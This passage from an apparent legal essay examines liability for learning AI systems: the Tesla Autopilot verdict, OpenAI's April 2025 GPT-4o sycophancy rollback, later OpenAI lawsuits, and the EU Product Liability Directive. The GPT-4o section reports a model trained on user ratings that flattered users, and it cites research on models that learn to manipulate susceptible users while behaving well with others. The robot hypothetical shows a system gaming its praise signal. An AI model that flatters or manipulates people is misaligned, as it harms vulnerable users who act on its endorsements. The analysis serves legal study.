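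McGee had already settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, so he was not a defendant. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and asked Bloom to end the case before trial. The claimants' experts had conceded that people without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that McGee might have been just as distracted in another car. One of them, Mary Cummings, agreed that it would be speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without Autopilot.

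To reach a jury, the claimants needed evidence that a defect in Autopilot was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the crash. Florida law also requires that the injury would not have happened without the defect, but the defect does not have to be the only or main cause.

Bloom thought the claimants had met this standard. She reasoned that letting untrained drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads "increased the likelihood" that they would rely on it where Tesla knew it would probably fail. With better safeguards, she wrote, McGee "would likely have been paying more attention". She acknowledged that no design could have guaranteed that he would leave his phone on the floor, but the claimants did not have to prove with certainty that he would have left it there.

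Like Calabresi in *Zuchowicz*, Bloom treated the increased risk as evidence of causation. The weak point is the inference from drivers in general to McGee, which rested mainly on his testimony that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. Tesla could reply that he also admitted he knew it was his job to watch the road. It was reasonable to leave that conflict to a jury.

The surviving claims were for strict product liability, but foreseeability still mattered because it is part of how Florida defines a defect. A design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. The claimants also argued that McGee's conduct could relieve Tesla of liability only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre".

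Tesla and Bloom described the accident differently. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) described McGee speeding through the dark with his foot on the accelerator, groping for his phone, running a stop sign and hitting the side of a vehicle parked off the road. Bloom described drivers who became complacent and relied too heavily on Autopilot. Her description fits the alleged defects better, because the missing safeguards were meant to prevent crashes by keeping drivers attentive. Much of Tesla's longer description lists ways in which McGee was inattentive.

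Tesla's best evidence was that McGee had pressed the accelerator. This overrode the cruise control, and the dashboard displayed a message that the car would not brake. That makes it harder to blame the crash on his trust in Autopilot, but it is relevant to whether the defect caused the crash, not to whether such crashes were foreseeable.

The failure-to-warn claim raised a causal problem like the one in Garcia's case. Tesla said McGee had never read the manual, so better wording could not have helped. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that the claim survived partly because drivers might have had trouble finding the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen. A company that makes its warnings hard to read cannot easily defend itself by saying that nobody read them.

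### A third of the blame

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver worked to some extent. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury valued the total losses at about $129 million, and these payments are 33 per cent of that.

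This resembles proportional liability, but the 33 per cent was Tesla's share of the fault, not the chance that Autopilot had caused the crash. If the jury had found only a 33 per cent chance of that, Tesla would have owed nothing. The jury first had to decide that a defect was probably a cause, and only then compared Tesla's fault with McGee's.

The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which made up most of the total. Bloom had allowed the jury to consider them because a jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

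Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It repeated that McGee alone caused the crash and said no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. It also argued that such verdicts would discourage companies from adding safety features. Bloom refused in February 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her view that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

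Tesla also says that punitive damages cannot exceed three times the compensatory damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla relies on an agreement made before the trial, and Tesla's motion also cites a limit in Florida law. If the limit applies to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

The case then went to a federal appeals court. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. Tesla had already cited *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. If the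 federal court also rejected punitive damages, Tesla would avoid paying most of the award, but the finding on causation would stand.

### Which design to compare

An increased-risk limit would probably not have saved Tesla, but it would have started an argument about what to compare. Tesla's motion argued that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting countless others. Suppose that for every 100 million miles on roads like this one, the number of serious crashes is as follows:

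| Design | Serious crashes |
|---|---|
| No Autopilot | 10 |
| Autopilot as sold | 8 |
| Autopilot with better safeguards | 6 |

The product made driving safer than having no Autopilot, but it caused two extra crashes for every six when compared with the better design. The comparison with the better design is the right one because the claimants complained about the missing safeguards, not about Autopilot itself. On that basis, the defect increased the risk of this kind of crash, so the limit would not exclude it.

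The claimants would have had an easier case if the court had accepted increased risk in place of proof of causation. On these figures, the missing safeguards account for two of every eight crashes, so the chance that their absence caused any particular crash is only 25 per cent (assuming the safeguards would not have caused any new crashes). A claim based only on statistics like these would fail under Florida's ordinary rule. The claimants won because they also had evidence about McGee, especially his record of inattention and what he expected the car to do. If the appeal court agrees with Tesla that the experts were only speculating about causation, the claim could fail, and a more generous rule would then change the outcome.

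### Other Autopilot cases

Other Autopilot cases have added little on causation. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides, by contrast, was a bystander, so Tesla could not reduce her family's damages by blaming her.

In a California case, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in 2023, killing the driver and injuring his brother. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and allowed a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. That claim would have required proof that a misleading statement led to the crash by influencing what the driver believed. Tesla settled in September 2026, before a jury could consider the question.

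### How much learning mattered

Neither Garcia's case nor Benavides's depended on a system that had changed after release. Garcia alleged that the defendants used Sewell's data to hold his attention and to collect more data for training their models. But the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered this only under her claim for unjust enrichment, where the issue was whether the defendants had profited unfairly from his data. To show that learning had made the chatbot more dangerous, she would have needed an expert to compare the model Sewell first used with the one he used ten months later, and to work out whether any change came from his own messages, other people's, or the company's decisions.

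In Benavides's case, learning mattered mainly as a source of evidence. Tesla said in its motion that the car had detected the Tahoe only through "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. If that is right, the detection does not prove that the car could have stopped. The 23 shutdowns were more damaging to Tesla because they showed that its system had repeatedly detected this driver's inattention.

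Two Florida rules in Tesla's case could cause more trouble for learning systems. A claimant must show that the defect existed when the product was in the manufacturer's possession, and a jury must judge the design by the technical knowledge available when the product was made, not when the injury occurred. Both rules are based on the assumption that a manufacturer finishes a product before handing it over.

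Suppose the developer of the care home's medicine-reminder system sells it in January and retrains it every week, and in July an update starts merging doses. The developer could argue that the system had no such defect when the care home bought it. An injured resident might answer that the retraining method was defective from the start, in which case the court would judge the method by what developers knew in January. Or the resident might argue that each update is a newly manufactured product, so the court should judge the July version by what developers knew in July. The second argument would usually be better for the resident, because the developer would by then have six months of evidence about how its retraining worked. Neither court had to choose between these approaches, but the pending suits against OpenAI may raise a similar question.

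## OpenAI's GPT-4o update: a model changed by its users' feedback

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it started to withdraw the new version, which flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. Users' ratings had helped cause the sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, which show unusually clearly how a model can change after release and what its developer knew at each stage.

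### How the ratings changed the model

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each update, engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of data and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring replies, as Cursor did when it retrained Composer. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct and safe and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and their weights.

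The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also included several other changes, such as to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

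Some invented scores show how this can happen. A user describes a rash business plan. A candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the scores are

candid: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering: 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 5 + 4*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Raising the weight from 40 to 45 per cent would therefore reverse what the model learns from this example, although nobody had decided to make it flatter people. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

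OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt when reading a reply, but it cannot show whether the advice turned out well a month later.

### What OpenAI checked before launch

The update generally did well in automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

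None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company had to weigh the testers' vague doubts against the good results from everything else. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

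The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured approval partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the developers had just trained the model to improve those ratings. A model trained this way should do well in the trial whether it has become more helpful or only more flattering.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so a user who noticed a warmer tone that weekend had no easy way to find out why.

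Microsoft's Tay is the standard early example of a chatbot that learned from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had induced it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat them. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft could have blamed those users for any injury because they were trying to corrupt Tay, and its posts were public. The people who rated GPT-4o's replies were using the rating buttons as OpenAI intended, and each saw only their own conversations. OpenAI could therefore hardly blame them, and it had more reason than Microsoft to look for a fault that no single user could see.

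### Was flattery a foreseeable failure?

In a hypothetical case, a woman with bipolar disorder tells ChatGPT on Saturday 26 April that she has stopped taking her medicine and has never felt better. The new version congratulates her. She stays off the medicine, and ten days later she is badly hurt in a car crash during a manic episode. She sues OpenAI for negligence.

She could easily show that flattery was a foreseeable result of training on approval. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five leading AI assistants were sycophantic, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these made up only 2 per cent of the total,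 and behaved well with everyone else. OpenAI's own rules for its models, the Model Spec, also discouraged sycophancy. Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first account links to a section on avoiding sycophancy in a version of the Model Spec dated 11 April, two weeks before the update.

The testers' doubts add little on this point, because the testers felt only that something was slightly off and did not identify a danger. The doubts are better evidence of breach, since they gave OpenAI a reason to look more closely before launching.

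OpenAI would do better to concede that flattery was foreseeable and argue that a car crash was not. It wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. But it had published research on such use that March. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, lists studies by the company and the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT and its effects on well-being. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about health, presumably because a bad answer could hurt someone. Like the care-home developer, which had its own check for wrong doses, OpenAI would struggle to claim it had never considered this kind of harm.

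The broader description of the accident, as used in *Hughes*, fits better here. If failing to test for sycophancy was careless, one reason is that a vulnerable person might act on bad encouragement, which is what the woman did. A court could still follow *Doughty* and describe the accident narrowly, as a crash caused by a change in the weighting of reward signals. Whether OpenAI behaved reasonably is a closer question, because many of its checks had gone well. Lord Reid's reasoning in the second *Wagon Mound* case would help the woman, because a test for sycophancy would have cost little compared with training the model.

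The same defence would be much weaker for an injury after the withdrawal. On 2 May OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the model's behaviour could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

### Did the update raise the risk?

A failure can be foreseeable even if it has hurt nobody. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written soon afterwards, notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update. Its author thought the update had made this much worse, but wanted to know how often such cases happened. A claimant would need that information, because alarming conversations from one weekend cannot show that such conversations were more common than usual.

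An expert could begin by giving the woman's message to each version of the model 1,000 times, with the same stored memory and system prompt. Suppose that the old version endorses her decision 20 times and the new one 60 times. If the update only added endorsements, the chance that it was responsible for the one she received is

(60 − 20) ÷ 60 = 67 per cent

But she had already stopped taking her medicine, and might have crashed whatever ChatGPT told her. Suppose that 10 per cent of similar patients are injured after an endorsement, and 5 per cent after a reply that urges them to see a doctor. For an injured patient, the chance that the endorsement made the difference is then 50 per cent. Combining the two (and treating them as independent) gives

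67 per cent × 50 per cent = about 33 per cent

Although the update tripled the rate of dangerous replies, it probably did not cause her crash. With only these figures as evidence, she would lose under the more-likely-than-not rule but recover a third of her loss under proportional liability. An increased-risk limit would not protect OpenAI, because the update made such crashes more likely. As in Garcia's case, *Wilsher* would probably stop an English court from accepting increased risk in place of proof of causation. Her own messages might be stronger evidence than any statistics. If she had written that she was cancelling an appointment with her psychiatrist because of ChatGPT's reply, a court could find causation in the ordinary way.

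Injury rates are harder to measure than rates of bad replies. A trial that randomly gives some users the new version is the fairest comparison, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. But if one user in 100,000 suffers a serious injury during a trial with 50,000 people in each group, the expected number of injuries in each group is 0.5. Researchers could not distinguish even a tripled risk from chance, so they would have to count something more common, such as replies that endorse stopping a medicine.

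A comparison of all users before, during and after the update would include far more people. OpenAI could probably count worrying conversations on that scale. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those figures don't measure how many users ChatGPT had harmed. The update was also fully in place for only about three days, and an injury might follow weeks later. An average over all users could hide a large effect on a few vulnerable ones, the pattern Williams and Carroll found.

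The right comparison depends on what the claimant says OpenAI did wrong. If the claim is that OpenAI launched the update without testing for sycophancy, an expert should compare the whole update with the previous version. If the claim is that OpenAI should not have trained on thumbs-up ratings, that comparison would also capture the effects of the other changes. The expert would need to compare the update with a version trained the same way but without the ratings, and only OpenAI could readily make that version.

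Foreseeability and increased risk draw on many of the same records, but for different purposes.

| Evidence | Use in showing foreseeability | Use in showing increased risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user's chat logs and stored memory | Whether the user had revealed an illness or a dangerous plan | Which replies the user received, and whether the user acted on them |
| Every model version and system prompt, with release times | What had changed and therefore needed testing | Lets experts repeat a conversation on each version |
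| Pre-launch tests and testers' notes | Which dangers the developer knew about or looked for | Scores for the same fault in the old and new versions |
| Results of trials with users | Whether there were early signs of trouble | A comparison between randomly chosen groups |
| Complaints and reports of injury | When the developer learned of the problem | Rates per million users before, during and after an update |
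| Published research | What a competent developer should have known | Shows a general tendency, not the effect of this update |
| Medical records | Little, unless the developer had seen them | Other possible causes of the injury |

The developer holds most of this evidence, but courts can order it to hand some over. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports on a 2026 case about a man accused of stalking his former girlfriend, in which a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs within days. For the April update, a log would need to record the time as well as the model's name, because OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and "GPT-4o" could have behaved differently for two people who used it that weekend.

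### Raine and the later claims of self-harm and delusion

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns a death about two weeks before the April update, not the update itself. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, including the one he used, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes their complaint, which calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They also allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material,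 but not conversations about self-harm.

In an amended complaint, the parents added that OpenAI had loosened its instructions to the model about self-harm in February 2025, and that Adam's use of ChatGPT then rose sharply. This before-and-after comparison is based on one person, and a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any instructions. Repeating his conversations under the old instructions would provide better evidence.

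OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it blamed his misuse and unforeseeable use of the product, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By that count the safeguards often worked, but the lawsuit concerns the occasions when they allegedly failed.

Many similar suits followed. In February 2026 a court order brought twelve of them together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage issues that the cases share, but it is not a ruling on whether the allegations are true.

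Some of the claimants blame a change of model. The family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). To prove that the upgrade mattered, the family would have to compare GPT-4o with the model before it. Comparing the flattering April version with the one OpenAI restored would help little, since both were versions of GPT-4o.

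The facts that make a harm foreseeable can also make it harder to prove what caused it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If so, the danger was visible in his messages, but OpenAI can argue that his illness would have led to the same result. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), who also say that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. That removes some rival explanations, but it also means there was less warning until he began writing to ChatGPT about suicide, which the suit says happened in late March.

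Another claim concerns harm to somebody who may never have used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that the chatbot intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. His estate brought a separate federal suit, which a judge allowed to continue alongside her estate's state case. That ruling concerned the overlap between the two suits and did not address causation (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

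In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability does not apply. If it wins that argument, the claimants will have to rely more on negligence. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these injuries.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so they may be able to win without proving that sycophancy injured a particular person.

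### Two shootings and what OpenAI knew

The Florida State University shooting, on 17 April 2025, also came before the update. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court, claiming that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The widow of one victim has also sued, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

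OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack. No ruling on these arguments has been reported. The first may not be enough at the duty stage, where Florida law requires only that a general risk be foreseeable, as in *Garcia*. It is stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have warned the police, because the company could not report a plan it had not detected.

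OpenAI had more warning before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. It had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff debated telling the police but decided against it, and she later opened a second account. Victims, relatives and the province have sued. On 7 December, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the claims (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It can no longer say that it knew nothing, so it argues that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

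The parties in this case also directly dispute whether updates increased a risk. The claimants say that changes in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to obtain violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer versions and said she would use another company's model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent. It adds that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times. If her complaint was about refusals, it suggests that the updates had made ChatGPT stricter. But neither figure shows what proportion of her violent requests succeeded before and after the updates, which the claimants need to prove. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the shooter's conversations wholesale and allowed only narrow redactions. An expert could calculate the proportion from the complete logs, but the parties still have to negotiate over them.

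## The European Union's product liability rules for software that keeps learning

In Florida, a claimant has to show that a product was already defective when it left the manufacturer, a test that is hard to apply to software that changes every week. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and keeps their basic principle, strict liability for defective products. But it also makes a company liable for defects that its software develops after sale, as long as the company can still update the software.

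A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law. This one applies to products that reach the market, or enter service, after 8 December 2026. (The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December.) The 1985 rules still cover older products, but a learning system already on sale could come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, because it then counts as a new product.

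In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law. Another twelve member states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Delay matters to claimants because they cannot normally rely on a directive against a private company. If a state misses the deadline, its courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

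### Software as a product

Article 4 of the Directive defines "product" to include software. Under Recital 13, this applies whether customers run the software on their own device or use it through the cloud. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles. They guide courts but do not bind them as the articles do.) The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. OpenAI's main argument in San Francisco, that ChatGPT is a service, would therefore be much weaker in Europe.

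Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a chatbot's bad advice might or might not count as information. In *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, Izquierdo Grau (2026) thinks AI will generally count as a component of a physical product or a service connected to one, and he doubts that the rules cover a chatbot that gives medical advice to a user with a fever. His first view is hard to reconcile with recital 13, which mentions standalone software and software supplied as a service. His doubt about medical advice is more persuasive, because the advice may count as information. A court might separate complaints about an app's design from complaints about the ideas its characters expressed, as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*. A claim that training on thumbs-up ratings made a chatbot dangerous would concern its design.

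Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. The Directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

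### Defects that appear after sale

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. Recital 32 adds that a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm this behaviour causes. So a developer cannot avoid liability merely by saying that it did not expect its system's behaviour.

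Foreseeability matters more for how people use the product, which has to be safe in any reasonably foreseeable use. That includes some misuse, such as the behaviour of children or the mistakes of an adult who loses concentration. It would probably include a driver reaching for a dropped phone.

The Directive leaves courts to decide how much safety people can expect from a system that learns. Izquierdo Grau reports two suggestions from Spanish scholars. María Luisa Atienza Navarro would consider whether the ability to learn makes an activity substantially less risky than when a human does it. Inmaculada Herbosa Martínez and Susana Navas Navarro would consider whether the manufacturer could have avoided or reduced the danger by adopting a reasonable alternative. The choice of test could decide a case like the one with invented crash figures for Autopilot, where the system was safer than having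 none but more dangerous than a version with better safeguards. It might pass Atienza Navarro's test but would probably fail the other. As in the Tesla case, the reasonable alternative seems the better comparison for a claim about a missing safeguard. Article 7 prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists, but a claimant can still point to a precaution that the manufacturer unreasonably left out.

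Courts normally judge a product as it was when it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, courts judge it as it was when that control ended. If control has not ended by the day of an accident, a court will presumably judge the product as it was that day.

Control has a broad meaning in the Directive. A company has it if it supplies updates, changes the product or authorises somebody else to do so. It also has control if it merely has the ability to supply updates, even if it never does. This affects the most obvious defence for a learning system, which is that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes that defence where the defect is due to any of the following within the manufacturer's control:

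- a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification.

Recital 50 makes clear that a company can be liable for defects that machine learning causes after release. The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a company can no longer avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after release if it could have sent a safety fix and did not. It has a stronger defence if it sent the fix and the owner failed to install it.

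The definition of a substantial modification combines foreseeability with increased risk. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the level of risk. Under Recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a change. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. A deployer that retrained a robot without the developer's consent could be liable in this way.

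### Help with proof

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But Article 9 of the Directive lets a claimant with a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not disclose that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

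Under Recital 46, products that lack legally required logs can be presumed defective. This partly solves the problem of missing records, for which *Fairchild* offered no remedy. However, a defendant only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include a version it has already deleted. Some of the safety rules that could trigger a presumption are also not yet in force. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU legislators have delayed a core part of the AI Act.

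Article 10(3) also requires a court to presume the causal link once the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. This is close to the inference that Calabresi drew in *Zuchowicz*. Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant would find them excessively difficult to prove but can show that they are likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to establish that difficulty.

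Article 10(4) will help claimants more in some countries than in others, because the Directive does not define "likely". Many national courts require a high degree of probability, so claimants there could benefit considerably. In Ireland, where a claimant already wins by proving that something is more likely than not, the provision may change little. Reed Smith notes that the draft laws in Finland and Sweden use milder terms for the difficulty a claimant must face, although the Directive does not expressly allow states to vary this requirement.

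The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, which distinguishes them from the *Fairchild* rule. Greif had to pay for Costello's cancer even though there was only about a 15 per cent chance that its asbestos had caused it. That chance is too low to count as likely, so Article 10(4) would not have helped her family. Article 10(3) could produce a result closer to *Fairchild*. In the example of the careless update that caused one in every three stove fires, if a claimant proves that the updated software was defective and that fires are a typical result, a court would presume that the defect caused any one of the three. The developer should win if it can show that the chance was only one in three. But a developer that had never measured the fire rate could not show this, and might have to pay for all three fires.

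The Directive has no general rule on remoteness, so German courts will probably keep applying the adequacy theory, which excludes harms that the defendant's conduct did not make appreciably more likely. The Directive does, however, bar a manufacturer from paying less because a third party's carelessness contributed to the accident. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the two bystanders all of their compensatory damages instead of a third, and would have had to recover McGee's share from him.

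### The undiscoverable-risk defence

A manufacturer can still escape liability under Article 11(1)(e) of the Directive by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew.

This defence resembles a foreseeability test but is much harder for a defendant to satisfy. The court in *The Wagon Mound* expected the charterers to know only what a reasonable person would have known, but a manufacturer relying on the European defence has to show that even the best-informed expert could not have found the problem. The maker of the cauldron covers in *Doughty* might well have failed to show this, because chemists discovered the danger once they looked, possibly without any new science.

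The defence also depends on what was known while the product was in the manufacturer's control, so a developer cannot rely only on what scientists knew at launch. If researchers publish a way to detect a fault in the second year, a developer that still issues updates in the third will struggle to argue that the fault was undiscoverable. The developer's own records weaken the defence further, since an expert could find a fault that appears in thousands of logs. The defence is most plausible in the first hours after an update, before evidence has accumulated, and for failures that no known test could reveal.

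As with foreseeability, much depends on how specifically the defect is described. A developer would argue that nobody could have discovered the exact habit its system would learn. A claimant would answer that the defect was a learning process without adequate limits, which experts already knew to be dangerous. Recital 32 supports the claimant because it treats the manufacturer as responsible for a system's ability to develop unexpected behaviour. If courts always accept the claimant's argument, the defence will rarely protect developers of learning systems.

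States can remove the defence, either by keeping existing exceptions to it or by adding new ones for particular types of product if the public interest justifies them. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A robot's manufacturer might therefore owe damages in Finland but not in Germany for the same defect.

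### A robot that puts boxes on the stairs

Suppose a family buys a home robot in January 2027. It tidies the house and learns from the family's praise, which they give mostly when the floor is clear. In January 2029 it begins leaving boxes on the stairs, because that is the quickest way to clear the floor. A week later, the grandmother trips over one and breaks her hip.

In one version of the story, the manufacturer can still send the robot updates over the internet. In the other, the robot learns entirely on its own hardware, and nobody, including the manufacturer, has been able to update it since the sale.

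| Issue | The manufacturer can still send updates | The manufacturer cannot send updates |
|---|---|---|
| When does a court judge the robot's safety? | Probably January 2029 | Probably January 2027 |
| Is there a defect? | Yes, because a safe robot does not block the stairs | Only if the way it learns was already unsafe |
| Did the defect cause the fall? | A court would presume so, since blocked stairs typically cause falls | The same, once she has proved a defect |
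| Can the manufacturer say that the defect arose later? | No | Yes, if it proves that this is probable |
| Which science counts for the undiscoverable-risk defence? | Knowledge up to January 2029 | Knowledge in January 2027 |
| Likely result | The manufacturer pays | Uncertain |

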